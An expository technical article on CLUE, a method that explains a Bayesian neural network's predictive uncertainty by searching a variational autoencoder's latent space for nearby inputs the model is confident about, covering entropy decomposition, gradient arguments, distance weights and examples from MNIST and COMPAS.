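# Explaining a model's uncertainty with counterfactuals from a generative model's latent space

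## What does it mean to explain a model's uncertainty by changing the input?

A counterfactual explanation of uncertainty is a slightly changed version of an input for which a machine-learning model gives a more confident output. Comparing the two versions points to what made the model unsure. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020; ICLR talk, 2021) introduced a method for finding such inputs called Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations, or CLUE. It uses two models, the one whose uncertainty needs explaining and another that has learned what realistic inputs look like.

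Handwritten digits are the simplest case. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) shows an ambiguous digit that is most easily changed into one the model confidently classifies as a 7 or a 9. If the ambiguity came from a short stroke hanging from the left end of the top bar, erasing the stroke would make the digit a 7, and extending it into a closed loop would make it a 9. Either change would alter only a small part of the image and show where the ambiguity is, which an uncertainty score alone cannot do.

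### Measuring how unsure a model is

A classifier outputs a probability for each class. Its predictive uncertainty, written H, is the entropy of those probabilities:

H(y | x) = −Σₖ p(y = k | x) log p(y = k | x)

Here x is the input, y the label, and the sum runs over the classes k. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A digit with probability 0.5 for 7 and 0.5 for 9 has an entropy of log 2, about 0.693 nats, and one with equal probabilities for all ten digits has 2.303. (The appendix of *Getting a CLUE* prints the formula without its minus sign. Taken literally, that version would make the most ambiguous inputs score lowest.)

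On MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of digits, Antorán and colleagues set a rejection threshold at an entropy of 0.5, which in nats corresponds to giving one digit a probability of about 0.8 and another about 0.2. Above the threshold, the system withholds its prediction and explains its uncertainty.

The probabilities come from a Bayesian neural network (BNN), an idea that Ley and colleagues credit to David MacKay's work of 1992. An ordinary network has one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A BNN has a probability distribution over weights. It starts from a prior p(w), and the training data D turn that into a posterior, p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w), which favours weights that fit the data. To predict, the network averages over all of them:

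p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The integral is intractable for a neural network, so in practice one draws weight samples from the posterior and averages the network's outputs across them. Antorán and colleagues drew 300 samples for MNIST and 100 for each of their tabular datasets.

Averaging over weight samples hides the source of the uncertainty, which matters for deciding what to do next. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg et al., 2017) splits the total entropy into two parts. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the predictions from individual weight samples. It reflects noise or class overlap, which more data of the same kind would not remove. The epistemic part is the remainder, which equals the mutual information between the label and the weights, or how much one would learn about the label by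 finding out the right weights.

If we draw only two weight samples for the ambiguous digit and both assign 0.5 to 7 and 0.5 to 9, the average prediction is 0.5/0.5 and the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats. All of it is aleatoric, because every plausible version of the network gives the two classes equal probability. If instead one sample assigns 0.99 to 7 and 0.01 to 9, and the other does the reverse, the average and total stay the same. But each sample now has an entropy of only 0.056 nats, so the aleatoric part is 0.056 and the epistemic part is 0.637. The epistemic part is large because the two versions of the network confidently predict different digits, a disagreement that more training data could resolve.

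For regression, where the output is a number with mean μ and variance σ², the same split applies to the total variance. It is the sum of an aleatoric part, the average of σ²(y | x, w) over the weights, and an epistemic part, the variance of μ(y | x, w) over the weights. H is then the standard deviation, the square root of the total variance.

Researchers dispute how well these formulas separate the two kinds of uncertainty. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) found incoherencies in both measures and questioned whether total uncertainty should be split into a sum of the two. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) reports that in tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the two estimates rise and fall together so closely that they hardly measure different things. *Measuring Orthogonality as the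 Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) concluded from its tests that neither the entropy split nor another common method separates the two.

Part of the problem comes from using a finite number of samples. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) works out which combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are then possible. With two samples and two classes, zero aleatoric uncertainty means that each sample gives one class a probability of 1. The total is then 0 if both samples give the same class and 0.693 nats if they give different ones, with no values in between. In general, the impossible combinations lie where the aleatoric part is below log 2 divided by the number of samples, a boundary the paper proves for two classes and conjectures for more. The boundary is 0.139 nats for an ensemble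 of five networks, but only about 0.002 for the 300 samples behind the MNIST results, so this limit hardly affects CLUE's original experiments. The correlations are a more serious worry. They don't affect the total H, which is what CLUE usually lowers, but they weaken any advice of the form "this uncertainty is epistemic, so collect more data".

### Counterfactual explanations, with and without causes

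The idea of explaining a model's output with a similar input that gets a different output is older than its use for uncertainty. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted explanations that people could use without understanding a model's internals. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells the applicant that it would have granted the loan at an income of £45,000. Several such statements may be true of one applicant, and the ideal one changes as little as possible. Wachter et al. describe this ideal with a phrase from philosophy, the "closest possible world".

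To find one, Wachter and colleagues hold the model fixed and adjust the input x′ to minimise

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the model's output, y′ the output one wants, d a distance from the original input x, and λ a weight that they raise until the output comes close enough to y′. CLUE keeps the distance but drops the target. Any output will do provided the model is confident in it, so the ambiguous digit may turn into a 7 or a 9. The predicted class need not change at all. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, Antorán and colleagues found that their counterfactuals only ever firmed up the existing prediction.

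In causal inference, "counterfactual" has a stronger meaning. It refers to what would have happened, consequences included, if someone had set a variable to a different value. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) illustrates the difference with a loan applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The model approves the loan if salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000, so the nearest counterfactual explanations are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people save 30% of what they earn. A raise to $85,000 then adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough for approval because 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The raise in the counterfactual explanation is two and a half times what the applicant needs. Ignoring consequences can also lead to recommendations that achieve too little. Moving a rice paddy 100 metres uphill cools it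 by about a degree, so a counterfactual that recommends a higher site may leave the predicted yield unchanged.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out of their explanations, partly because accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to convey to a lay audience. Antorán and colleagues also leave causes out. "With no prior convictions, the model would be confident about this person" is therefore a statement about the model. It doesn't describe how the person's life would have gone without the convictions, so it is a poor basis for advice.

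### Realistic inputs and the model that supplies them

A search for the closest input with a different output can return an input that makes no sense. When Wachter and colleagues explained a model of law students' grades, in which race was coded as 0 or 1, their first search returned values for race of 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. They fixed this by restricting the variable to 0 or 1. A similar fix doesn't work for images, because no rule about single pixels separates a digit from noise. Wachter and colleagues concluded that a counterfactual should be a possible input at least as much as a close one, and that more research was needed before the approach could be reliable for images.

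The manifold hypothesis is the usual way to make "possible input" precise. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 pixels, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space, where almost every point looks like static. The hypothesis, as stated in *The Intrinsic Manifolds of Radiological Images and their Role in Deep Learning* (2022), is that real data lie near a surface of far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Its intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways an image can vary while staying realistic, such as in the slant of a digit or the size of its loop.

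*Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites an estimate of 7 to 13 for the intrinsic dimension of MNIST as a whole. The number depends a good deal on the estimator. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight estimators on 6,742 images of the digit 1, for which the expected answer is 8 to 11. Six gave values between 7.9 and 13, one gave 15.4 and one gave 84.7. Treating the data as a single surface is also a simplification. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) found that intrinsic dimension differs widely between classes in most of the image datasets it examined, which fits a collection of separate manifolds better than a single one. An input halfway between a 7 and a 9 may therefore lie in a gap between manifolds.

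Nobody can write the manifold down, so CLUE approximates it with an auxiliary generative model, in the original work a variational autoencoder (VAE), a design that Ley and colleagues credit to Kingma and Welling (2013). A VAE describes each input by a short list of numbers, the latent code z, and has three components:

- The prior p(z) is a fixed distribution over codes, usually a standard bell curve in each dimension.
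- The decoder p(x | z) turns a code into an input.
- The encoder q(z | x) goes backwards, from an input to a distribution over the codes that could have produced it.

During training, the encoder compresses each example into a code z and the decoder rebuilds the example from that code. Both are adjusted so that the rebuilt version resembles the original and the codes stay near the prior. The prior and decoder together define a distribution over inputs, p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz.

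For MNIST, Antorán and colleagues used codes of 20 numbers. CLUE starts from the encoder's code for the uncertain input and looks for a code whose decoded input has lower uncertainty H but stays close to the original. Most such steps yield something digit-like, but some regions of the latent space decode poorly. When Antorán and colleagues trained a VAE with two latent dimensions, digits of the same class formed clusters, and codes between the clusters decoded into poor digits that the BNN was unsure about.

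The decoder produces every feature of the input from one code, so a small move in latent space tends to change several features together, in combinations that occur in the data. By contrast, Wachter and colleagues' definition holds all the other variables constant. Changing features together does not make the explanation causal, because a VAE learns which values occur together, not which values cause others.

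### Why explain the uncertainty and not the prediction

Antorán and colleagues argue against applying methods that explain predictions to uncertain cases. An uncertain prediction may well be wrong, and accidents of training, such as the random starting weights or the order of the examples, may have determined which way it went. An explanation of that prediction would then largely be an explanation of the accidents. Antorán and colleagues therefore propose using feature-importance methods for confident predictions and CLUE for uncertain ones. Ley and colleagues go further and hold that the uncertainty should be explained before the prediction. Feature-importance methods such as LIME and SHAP also have a practical problem. They score how much each feature contributes to a given class, so the user has to pick the class, and that choice is arbitrary when the model gives 7 and 9 a probability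 of 0.5 each.

The evidence Antorán and colleagues cited for unreliable explanations is narrower than their argument. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues compared feature attributions for the same inputs from two models, one trained on the inputs' domain and one trained on a different domain. The attributions looked alike, so a person inspecting them would have no warning that an input came from outside the model's training domain. This result is little evidence about an ordinary digit that happens to be ambiguous.

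In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how sharply SHAP scores change when the input changes slightly, and compared this instability with aleatoric uncertainty on ten tabular datasets. When they measured aleatoric uncertainty with the entropy split, the rank correlation was positive on all ten datasets, ranging from 0.14 to 0.56. With two other measures of aleatoric uncertainty, it was positive in 17 of 20 comparisons. So feature scores tend to be less stable where classes overlap, though the link is moderate.

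Zhu and colleagues draw a different practical conclusion from it, however. Where aleatoric uncertainty is high, they would offer an ordinary counterfactual of the prediction, because the nearest training example with another label is then usually close by. Where epistemic uncertainty is high, they would give no explanation and report only that the model lacks training. The counterfactual they retrieved for the MNIST image with the highest epistemic uncertainty was meaningless. CLUE offers explanations in both cases. The results from Zhu and colleagues also don't show that an explanation of the uncertainty is more stable than an explanation of the prediction. H is computed from the same network, so chance differences in training can affect it too.

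The case for CLUE therefore depends heavily on what people could do with its explanations. Antorán and colleagues name two uses. A data scientist who builds a model of loan defaults could learn which features drive the uncertainty, notice that certain age, gender or racial groups are under-represented in the training data, and collect more data from them. This use requires epistemic uncertainty, so the doubts about separating it from aleatoric uncertainty apply here too. In the clinical use, a system that advises on treatment would alert the doctor when an output is too uncertain to rely on, and would mark the features that are anomalous under the model so that the doctor knows where to look.

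*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) presents a rival method that scores each feature's share of the uncertainty directly, without a counterfactual or an auxiliary generative model. In a user study with medical experts, these scores raised confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in incorrect ones, compared with showing the uncertainty alone. This is some evidence that doctors benefit from knowing the source of a model's uncertainty, though counterfactuals may not help them in the same way.

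One of Wang and colleagues' cases also shows a limit that counterfactuals share. A lung-cancer model gave a false positive for a 71-year-old man who smoked and drank but was otherwise healthy. The overall uncertainty was 0.916, and the feature "Smoker" accounted for 0.48 of it, the largest share of any feature they list. An oncologist who read this replied that a yes-or-no entry was not enough, and that one had to know how much the man smoked. This kind of uncertainty is aleatoric for the model because data from more patients with the same yes-or-no entry would not remove it, but asking the patient how much he smoked might. A counterfactual could switch "Smoker" to "No" and so draw attention to the right entry in the record, but it could not show that the number of cigarettes is needed, because the model has no such input.

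## How does the latent search work, and why not change the input directly?

The most direct way to make a model more confident about an input is to find how its uncertainty H changes with each feature and adjust the features accordingly. The gradient ∇ₓH gives the rate at which H rises as each feature increases, and it is quick to calculate for a neural network. An earlier method worked this way, but it failed on images, which is the main reason CLUE searches a latent space.

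### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis is an old technique that scores an input feature by how strongly a network's output responds to small changes in it. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, applied it to the uncertainty instead of the output. For a test set of N inputs, the score of feature i is

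Iᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ |∂H(y | xₙ) / ∂xₙ,ᵢ|

H can be the total uncertainty or either of its parts, epistemic or aleatoric. Depeweg and colleagues computed separate scores for the two parts and checked them on an artificial problem, y = 7 sin(x₁) + 3 |cos(x₂/2)| ε, where ε is random noise. As expected, x₂ had the high aleatoric score, since the size of the noise depends only on x₂, and x₁ had the high epistemic score, since the 500 training points thin out as x₁ increases.

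On real data, the scores revealed inputs that predictions alone would have missed. In a dataset on a naval vessel's gas turbine, the temperature and pressure of the air entering the compressor are the same in every row. The network had therefore learned no effect of either on its prediction, but both had high epistemic scores because any other value would be outside its training data.

These scores are averages, so they describe the model in general and can't explain its uncertainty about one particular input. Antorán and colleagues built a local version to compare with CLUE. It takes a single step of size η against the gradient:

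x′ = x₀ − η ∇ₓH(y | x₀)

The result x′ is a counterfactual for the input x₀. Averaging the absolute changes over a test set gives the scores Iᵢ multiplied by η.

One weakness of both versions is that they consider each feature in isolation, as Depeweg and colleagues acknowledge. Another is that a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of an input, while uncertainty is strongly non-linear. With two classes and a probability p for the first, the slope of the entropy is

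∂H/∂xᵢ = log((1 − p)/p) · ∂p/∂xᵢ

At p = 0.5, where the model is most uncertain, the logarithm is zero, so every feature has zero sensitivity. At p = 0.55 the factor is only −0.20, compared with −1.39 at p = 0.8. A large step can also overshoot and raise H. In a workshop version of their paper, Antorán and colleagues reported that they had to keep η very small to avoid this, which left the method with little effect.

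### Adversarial examples for uncertainty

Images pose a different problem, because a single gradient step can sharply lower the uncertainty without explaining it. *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Antorán Cabiscol, 2019), the master's thesis in which CLUE originated, shows an MNIST digit whose aleatoric entropy fell from 0.856 to 0.125 nats after one step against the gradient. The new image is the same ambiguous digit covered in noise, and a person cannot tell from it why the network was unsure before or why it is confident now. The step even brightened pixels that are black in every MNIST image. Averaging the gradients over the whole test set produced a map of "important" pixels that looked like white noise.

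Antorán and colleagues call such an image an adversarial example for uncertainty. Ordinary adversarial examples are inputs with small, deliberately chosen changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Here the changes make the classifier confident for no good reason. This is easy in high dimensions because small effects add up across many pixels. Suppose H changes by an average of 0.05 nats per unit of brightness in each of the 784 pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.02 in the direction that lowers H would then reduce it by about 0.78 nats, more than the entire uncertainty of a prediction split evenly between 7 and 9.

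Even a Bayesian neural network may not resist this, because its epistemic uncertainty doesn't grow in every direction as an input moves away from the training data, though in principle it should. On a toy problem with two input features, Antorán and colleagues found that their network's epistemic uncertainty grew only along the vertical axis. A search that can move anywhere in input space tends to find the directions in which the network stays confident. Antorán Cabiscol also tested the one-step method on simulated data with known true uncertainty. On the tabular datasets, most of the reduction in the network's uncertainty was not matched by a reduction in the true uncertainty.

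The remedy is to allow only changes that keep the input realistic. *xGEMs* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with data that lie along a parabola in the plane and a classifier with a straight decision boundary. An adversarial search leaves the parabola and crosses the boundary where no data could occur, while a search restricted to the parabola crosses it at a possible data point. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports the same contrast for images. Ordinary adversarial examples almost always left the data manifold, whereas those found by a gradient search in a latent space were meaningful edits, such as removing the tail of a handwritten character.

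### What the decoder does to the gradient

The chain rule shows why searching in latent space has this effect. Write g(z) for the input that the decoder produces from the code z, and J for the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each feature of g(z) with respect to each number in z. For CLUE's MNIST model it has 784 rows and 20 columns. Each column is a pattern of pixel changes, the one that results from nudging one latent number. The gradient of the uncertainty with respect to the code is then

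∇_z H = Jᵀ ∇ₓH

Each of its 20 entries measures how well the pixel gradient matches one of the decoder's patterns. A small step of size η against this gradient changes the image by approximately

Δx ≈ −η J Jᵀ ∇ₓH

which is always a combination of the columns of J. Any part of the pixel gradient that is perpendicular to all the columns drops out.

For example, suppose that images have three pixels, where the first two always have the same brightness and the third is always black. The decoder is then g(z) = (z, z, 0), and J is the single column (1, 1, 0). If the gradient of the network's uncertainty is (−0.2, −0.1, −0.9), the direct method changes the image by η × (0.2, 0.1, 0.9), which mostly brightens the pixel that should stay black. The latent gradient is −0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3, so the latent step changes the image by η × (0.3, 0.3, 0). The first two pixels still match, and the third stays black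 however large its gradient is.

Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, which studies attacks that reconstruct private training images from a classifier, also by searching the latent space of a generative model. They point out that J Jᵀ is an orthogonal projection only if the columns of J are perpendicular and of length one. In the three-pixel example, an orthogonal projection would give η × (0.15, 0.15, 0), half the change made by the latent step. In general, the step favours directions in which the decoder's output responds strongly to the code, so it depends on the decoder as well as on the predictor.

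Peng and colleagues also found that, for classifiers of face images, the gradient of the classification loss lay only slightly more in the generator's directions than a random vector would. A random vector in d dimensions has about √(k/d) of its length in a k-dimensional subspace, which is 0.16 for CLUE's 20 latent dimensions and 784 pixels. If uncertainty gradients behave the same way, most of the gradient that the direct method follows is irrelevant to realistic images. This is plausible because entropy and classification loss are both functions of the same class probabilities, but Peng and colleagues did not test uncertainty or Bayesian networks.

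The chain rule keeps the search within what the decoder can produce, but that includes the poor digits between clusters. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) makes this objection to plain gradient descent in latent space. Plain gradient descent treats the space as flat, so its path isn't guaranteed to stay on the data manifold. The paper proposes deriving a curved geometry from a well-calibrated decoder and taking gradient steps that account for it.

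### Latent searches before CLUE

Joshi and colleagues searched for counterfactuals in this way before CLUE, with a method called xGEMs. It encodes an input and adjusts its code by gradient steps until the classifier's label switches to a chosen target, with a penalty for moving away from the original. They used it to expose bias in hair-colour classifiers, training one on a broad set of faces and another on a set in which all the black-haired people were male and all the blond people were female. Moving a face across the decision boundary changed its apparent gender in 17% of cases for the first classifier and 43% for the second.

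*Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) describes a follow-up method, REVISE, that uses the same kind of search to advise people whom a model has turned down for credit. One suggested profile, however, had a most recent bill of about 2,060 and a maximum bill over the last six months of about 1,549, which is impossible if the six months include the most recent bill. The generative model had learned which values tend to occur together, but not that a maximum can't be smaller than one of the values it covers.

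CLUE takes over this machinery and replaces the target label with the model's uncertainty.

### The objective and the algorithm

CLUE looks for the code z that minimises

L(z) = H(y | g(z)) + d(g(z), x₀)

The first term is the model's uncertainty about the decoded input. The second is the distance from the decoded input to the original, and its weight determines how much the input can change for a given drop in uncertainty. The explanation is the decoded input at the minimum, x_CLUE = g(z_CLUE). H can be any measure of uncertainty that is differentiable with respect to the input, so the same search can target epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty alone.

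The algorithm of Antorán and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Encode the original input x₀ and take the mean of the encoder's distribution as the starting code.
2. Decode the current code into an input.
3. Run this input through the BNN and compute H.
4. Add the distance from x₀ to get the loss L.
5. Backpropagate the loss through the BNN and the decoder to get its gradient with respect to z, and update z. The weights of both networks stay fixed.
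6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the loss stops improving, then decode the final code.

Antorán Cabiscol shows the procedure on a digit for which the BNN gave high probabilities to both 7 and 9. The search ended at a similar-looking digit that the BNN confidently classified as a 7.

The updates use Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each latent number separately. The image therefore no longer changes by exactly −η J Jᵀ ∇ₓH, but to first order the change is still a combination of the decoder's patterns, so the chain-rule argument holds. Antorán and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.1, with which Adam typically moves each latent number by at most about 0.1 per iteration. They run 3 to 35 iterations, so a number can move by up to roughly 3.5 standard deviations of the prior. That is enough to reach another cluster of digits, but the search is still local.

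The search stops early if three iterations in a row each lower the loss by less than a hundredth of its initial value (less than 0.012 if the loss starts at 1.2). The earlier thesis and workshop paper ran 5 to 30 iterations, and the thesis used gradient descent with momentum. Neither stopping rule depends on the rejection threshold, so CLUE may stop for lack of progress while the model is still too unsure to be trusted. REVISE instead stops when the decision flips.

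The search is fairly fast. In the thesis, explaining a batch of 2,000 MNIST images took 53 seconds, about 27 milliseconds per image, on a graphics processor that was already old at the time. The one-step method took 1.7 seconds for the whole batch. Antorán Cabiscol describes that method as a single step of CLUE without a generative model, and he takes CLUE's better results as evidence that the generative model helps. But the comparison doesn't isolate the generative model's effect, because CLUE also takes many more steps and has a distance penalty. A fairer test would run the full iterative search directly on the pixels, with the same penalty.

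*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) still uses the same basic loop. It encodes an image, follows the gradient of a model's output in latent space and decodes the result. The method works with any generative model that has a suitable low-dimensional latent space.

More recent work dispenses with the iterations. One of the methods in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) approximates the classifier by a linear score w·z in latent space, then moves the code along a chosen direction v by exactly the amount that reverses the sign of the score:

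δ = −2 (w·z)/(w·v) · v

This is much faster than a search but would not help with an uncertain input. When a model is uncertain between two classes, its score is near zero, and reversing that score gives another near zero, so the new input is just as ambiguous. A closed-form version of CLUE would have to target a fixed, confident score instead. It would also need a good linear approximation of the uncertain region, which is harder to get for a BNN because its weight samples disagree.

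### Where the search starts

The loss has many local minima, so the result depends on the starting code. Antorán and colleagues compared starting from the encoder's mean for the original input with starting from a code of all zeros, which is the centre of the prior regardless of the input. On MNIST, both starts removed similar amounts of uncertainty, but the encoder start changed the image less. On Credit, a dataset about credit-card defaults with the second-largest number of features, the encoder start kept the counterfactuals slightly closer to the originals. On the three smaller tabular datasets, the two starts gave indistinguishable results.

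Antorán and colleagues suggest that the encoder's mean lies near a local minimum of the distance term, because it already decodes to something close to the original. The uncertainty term may be too weak to move the search away from this minimum, in which case the search changes only the few features that lower H the most. If the model is already confident about an input, the search should stay near that minimum.

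The search can also get stuck in the same basin when it should leave. The formula for the slope of the entropy suggests that this risk is greatest for the most ambiguous inputs, because the gradient of H shrinks towards zero as two classes approach a tie. The distance term can then outweigh this gradient even when there is a nearby input about which the model would be much more confident.

A good starting point matters even more for generative models that have no encoder, such as generative adversarial networks (GANs). Antorán and colleagues note that CLUE could work with a GAN if there were another way to find a first code. The 2025 paper on latent-space attacks mentions one option, which is to search separately for the code that best reproduces the input.

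### Features that are categories

Gradient descent needs quantities that can change gradually, but a criminal charge is either a felony or a misdemeanour. Antorán and colleagues represent a categorical feature as a list of 0s with a single 1 marking the category. The decoder outputs a score for each category, but the BNN should receive a definite choice. A small change in the scores usually leaves that choice the same, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the search.

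CLUE gets around this with the straight-through estimator. On the forward pass, the BNN receives a definite category. On the backward pass, the algorithm computes the gradient as if the choice were a softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into probabilities. If the decoder slightly prefers "felony", the BNN receives "felony", but the gradient can still indicate that "misdemeanour" would lower the uncertainty. After enough updates in that direction, the category flips. The gradient is biased because it comes from the softmax rather than the definite choice given to the BNN, but Antorán and colleagues report that it works well in practice. The estimator also avoids the in-between values for race that Wachter and colleagues ran into.

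### How the results are shown

Because one latent code determines every feature, a CLUE usually changes all of them at least a little. Antorán Cabiscol observed large changes to a few features and tiny changes to the rest, which he attributed to the VAE's limited capacity. Showing every change would obscure the explanation with reconstruction noise, so CLUE filters what the user sees.

For tabular data, the display shows every change of category, but it shows a continuous feature only if it has moved by at least 15 percentile points relative to the training data. In one of the thesis's examples, from the Boston housing dataset, two of 13 features passed this filter. The number of pupils per teacher rose from 15.1 to 19.5 (from the 12th to the 57th percentile), and the share of residents of low socioeconomic status fell from 34% to 16%. The predicted house price barely changed, from $15,050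 to $16,200, while the aleatoric standard deviation fell from $3,740 to $2,290. However, the lower standard deviation is for the complete decoded input, which includes changes to the 11 hidden features, so the two visible changes alone might not reduce it as much.

Percentiles put dollars, months and ratios on a common scale, but they can exaggerate small changes. In one of the thesis's examples from the Credit dataset, a client's payment delay fell from 1.00 to 0.92 months, or two to three days. This counted as a drop from the 62nd to the 36th percentile, probably because many clients have a delay of exactly one month and any decrease moves a client past all of them. Antorán Cabiscol calls the approach "somewhat tentative" and suggests that proper tests of statistical significance would improve it.

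For images, Antorán and colleagues take the difference between the counterfactual and the original, Δx = x_CLUE − x₀, and square each pixel's value while keeping its sign:

Δ_CLUE = |Δx| · Δx

Squaring each pixel's change makes large differences stand out and faint ones fade. A pixel that has brightened by 0.9 gets a value of 0.81, and one that has brightened by 0.1 gets 0.01, so the ratio between them grows from 9 to 81. In the thesis's maps, red marks strokes that the search added and blue marks strokes it removed.

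Even a well-filtered display shows only one of several possible answers. Antorán and colleagues demonstrate this with a person from the COMPAS dataset. By adding a little random noise to the starting code and repeating the search, they obtained four alternatives:

| | Age | Race | Sex | Charge | Prior convictions | Uncertainty below threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | over 45 | African-American | female | felony | 1 | no |
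| First | over 45 | African-American | female | misdemeanour | 0 | yes |
| Second | 25–45 | African-American | male | misdemeanour | 0 | yes |
| Third | 25–45 | African-American | male | felony | 1 | yes |
| Fourth | 25–45 | Asian | female | felony | 1 | no |

The threshold for this dataset is an entropy of 0.2, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for one of the two outcomes. The first and third alternatives both reach it, but they share no changes. A user who saw only the first would attribute the model's uncertainty to the woman's criminal record, and one who saw only the third would attribute it to her age and sex.

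The table also seems to conflict with the paper's explanation of why CLUEs never changed the predicted class on COMPAS. Antorán and colleagues say that the class depends only on age and prior convictions, and that CLUEs alter only the other features. But all four alternatives in the table alter age or prior convictions.

The fourth alternative changes the woman's age group and race, but the model's uncertainty is still too high. Antorán and colleagues saw similar failures in rare cases on MNIST and attribute them to an unlucky starting code. The algorithm returns its last code even if the search fails, so a system that uses CLUE has to compare the final uncertainty with the threshold before presenting the result as an explanation.

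## How is lower uncertainty traded off against staying close?

The distance term in CLUE's objective has two parts, one for the input and one for the model's prediction:

d(x, x₀) = λₓ dₓ(x, x₀) + λ_y d_y(f(x), f(x₀))

Here x is the decoded input g(z), and f gives the model's prediction. The weights λₓ and λ_y set the penalty for moving away from the original. If λₓ is 0.1, changing a feature by one unit is worthwhile only if it lowers H by more than 0.1.

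### Distance between inputs

For dₓ, Antorán and colleagues use the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes in all the features:

dₓ(x, x₀) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − x₀,ᵢ|

CLUE uses the L1 distance to encourage sparse explanations, which change few features. Suppose that λₓ is 0.1 and that two features can lower H, one by 0.3 per unit of change and the other by 0.05. Under the L1 distance, only the first is worth changing. Under a squared distance, a small change adds almost no penalty, so the second feature would also move, by 0.25 units. The L1 distance favors sparsity less strongly in CLUE than in this example, because the decoder can rarely change one feature alone.

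The L1 distance is still a common choice. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) applies it in all of its counterfactual searches, including the latent search REVISE.

To add up changes in dollars, months and criminal charges on a common scale, Antorán and colleagues rescale every continuous feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each categorical feature is a list of 0s and 1s, and switching its category changes two entries, so the switch counts as a distance of 2. Turning a felony into a misdemeanour therefore adds as much distance as moving a continuous feature by two standard deviations.

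This exchange rate is convenient, but it isn't based on knowledge of criminal justice. In *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025) argue that a realistic distance has to suit the application and that finding one remains an open problem. They also warn against generating counterfactuals with a flawed distance and then judging them by the same distance. Antorán and colleagues use the L1 distance for both purposes in some of their tests.

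### Choosing the weight on the input distance

Antorán and colleagues choose λₓ separately for each dataset by cross-validation, aiming for an uncertainty term and a distance term of similar size. They report λₓ multiplied by the number of input dimensions, which is the price of changing every dimension by one unit:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Measure of H | λₓ × input dimensions | Rejection threshold |
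|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | law students' grades | standard deviation | 1.5 | 1 |
| COMPAS | reoffending | entropy | 2 | 0.2 |
| Wine | quality of red wine | standard deviation | 2.5 | 2 |
| Credit | credit-card default | entropy | 3 | 0.5 |
| MNIST | handwritten digit | entropy | 25 | 0.5 |

MNIST has 784 pixels, so λₓ is about 0.03 per pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white adds 0.032 nats to the objective. Removing all the uncertainty of an even split between 7 and 9 lowers the objective by 0.693 nats, enough to offset about 22 such changes. That many pixels can close a small loop but not redraw the digit. Antorán and colleagues gave MNIST a much larger total weight because many of its pixels are always black. Those pixels hardly ever change, so they lower the average change per pixel.

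The rule about similar sizes makes the two terms comparable across a dataset, but it is unrelated to the rejection threshold or to what a user would consider a small change. It also can't guarantee a good balance for any particular input.

In the earlier thesis, Antorán Cabiscol set the distance weight for every dataset to 5 divided by the number of input dimensions. He also varied the numerator between 0 and about 8 on simulated versions of MNIST and Wine. Larger values kept the counterfactuals closer to the originals, but with diminishing returns. The VAE's reconstruction error set a minimum distance, since the decoder slightly alters even the original input. The true uncertainty of the counterfactuals rose steadily with the weight on MNIST but barely changed on Wine.

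Antorán Cabiscol concluded that CLUE is insensitive to this weight, which makes it easy to tune but less flexible. His conclusion doesn't cover the weight of 25 later used for MNIST, about three times the largest he tried.

### Distance between predictions

The second part of the distance, d_y, discourages CLUE from changing the prediction along with the uncertainty. This would suit a doctor who wants to know what would make the model more certain of its current diagnosis, not how a different patient might get a confident diagnosis of something else. For regression, d_y is the mean squared difference between the two predictions. For classification, it is the cross-entropy, which is large when the new prediction assigns low probability to the outcomes that the target favours.

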